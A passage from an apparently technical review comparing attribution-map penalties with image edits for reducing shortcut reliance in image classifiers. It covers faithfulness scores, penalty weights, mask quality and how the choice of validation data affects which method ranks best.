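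One reason is that a network that relies on a shortcut can be easy to explain. If a corner square determines the prediction, a good map highlights the square, and replacing those few pixels immediately changes the prediction. But a garment has sleeves, edges and a collar, so the network may still recognise it after some of these are removed.

Two networks can get very different scores even if a map ranks the pixels well for both. Suppose both networks keep their predictions for the first 18 of 20 steps when the least relevant pixels are removed first. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, the shortcut network changes its prediction at step 1, while the other network keeps its prediction for four steps. The formula then gives 5.51 for the shortcut network and 2.31 for the other. The second score is lower because that network's evidence is spread over more pixels, not because its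 map is worse.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that training may move the map towards the garment more than it changes what the network uses. With all four additions and a strong link to the corner square, accuracy, reliance on the garment and attribution mass all improved, but the faithfulness score fell. The network could still have been somewhat sensitive to the square after the map had largely stopped highlighting it. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

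### How far the result applies

The study used only one attribution signal, the plain input gradient, so it provides little evidence about penalties that search for large gradients near the input, as R4 does, or that use relevance propagation, as ISNet does. Both outperformed the plain gradient penalty in their developers' tests, and ISNet also outperformed a system that erased X-ray backgrounds.

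The penalties may also have been too weak. The largest weight was 1, and the outside penalty was sometimes a hundredth of the classification loss, especially for the transformer. Ross and colleagues recommended making the two terms similar in size. Dembinsky and colleagues considered this range of weights sufficient because small weights already changed the maps and larger ones had little further effect. But they also found that changes in the maps poorly predict changes in behaviour, so a larger weight might still have improved accuracy.

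The data are simple and the masks are exact. Cutting out a real animal can remove its legs or leave part of the background, which would make foreground-only training less effective. Bad masks would also harm penalties, but not necessarily as much. In the typology's test with half-covered squares, the harm was far greater for image edits than for penalties.

In Chang and colleagues' camera-trap test, which used natural images, the gradient penalty also scored higher than either edit alone. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that penalties can be useful when the target for the attribution map is well grounded in how the data arise. They cite work on finding crack tips in materials, where the target came from the physical stress around the crack.

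### How the choice of settings affects the ranking

The performance of any method with an adjustable weight depends on the images used to choose that weight. Suppose a penalty has the accuracies below at two weights, while an image edit with no adjustable weight is 92% accurate when the shortcut works and 75% accurate when it fails.

| Penalty weight | Shortcut works | Shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
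| 0.1 | 95% | 60% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% |

Someone with validation images in which the shortcut fails would choose a penalty weight of 1, and the penalty would score 80%, compared with 75% for the edit. With only biased images, they would choose a weight of 0.1, and the penalty would score 60%, below the edit's 75%.

All the image-classification comparisons in this section used some information about the shifted data to choose settings. Viviano and colleagues used a validation set with the same reversed link as the test set, and the gradient-based penalties were still generally more sensitive to their settings than the other methods. Plumb and colleagues tuned for accuracy on the balanced distribution, and the typology used the test results themselves.

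Dembinsky and colleagues write in the main text that they chose the weight with the highest accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts, but in an appendix that they tuned it on a validation set. If they used the test set, the reported gains are too high. If a method had no effect at any of the five weights and its measured accuracy varied between weights with a standard deviation of one point, picking the best weight would still produce an apparent gain of about 1.2 points on average. That bias could explain much of a 1.6-point gain but only a small part of a 4.8-point one, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

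Dembinsky and colleagues also tried choosing the weights by plausibility, faithfulness or reliance on the garment. Which method looked most successful could depend on the criterion, and improving one measure did not reliably improve the others.

A fairer comparison would test a strong current penalty method, such as R4 or ISNet, against a strong image-editing method, such as background swaps, using the same network, the same masks and similar computation for tuning. It would choose the settings twice, once on pictures that all follow the shortcut and once with a small set of exceptions, because users may have either. The final test would use separate natural photographs that don't resemble the edited training pictures and report accuracy for each combination of object and shortcut. Both families would also need a run with wrong masks, which for edits means replacing an unrelated region of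 the same size.
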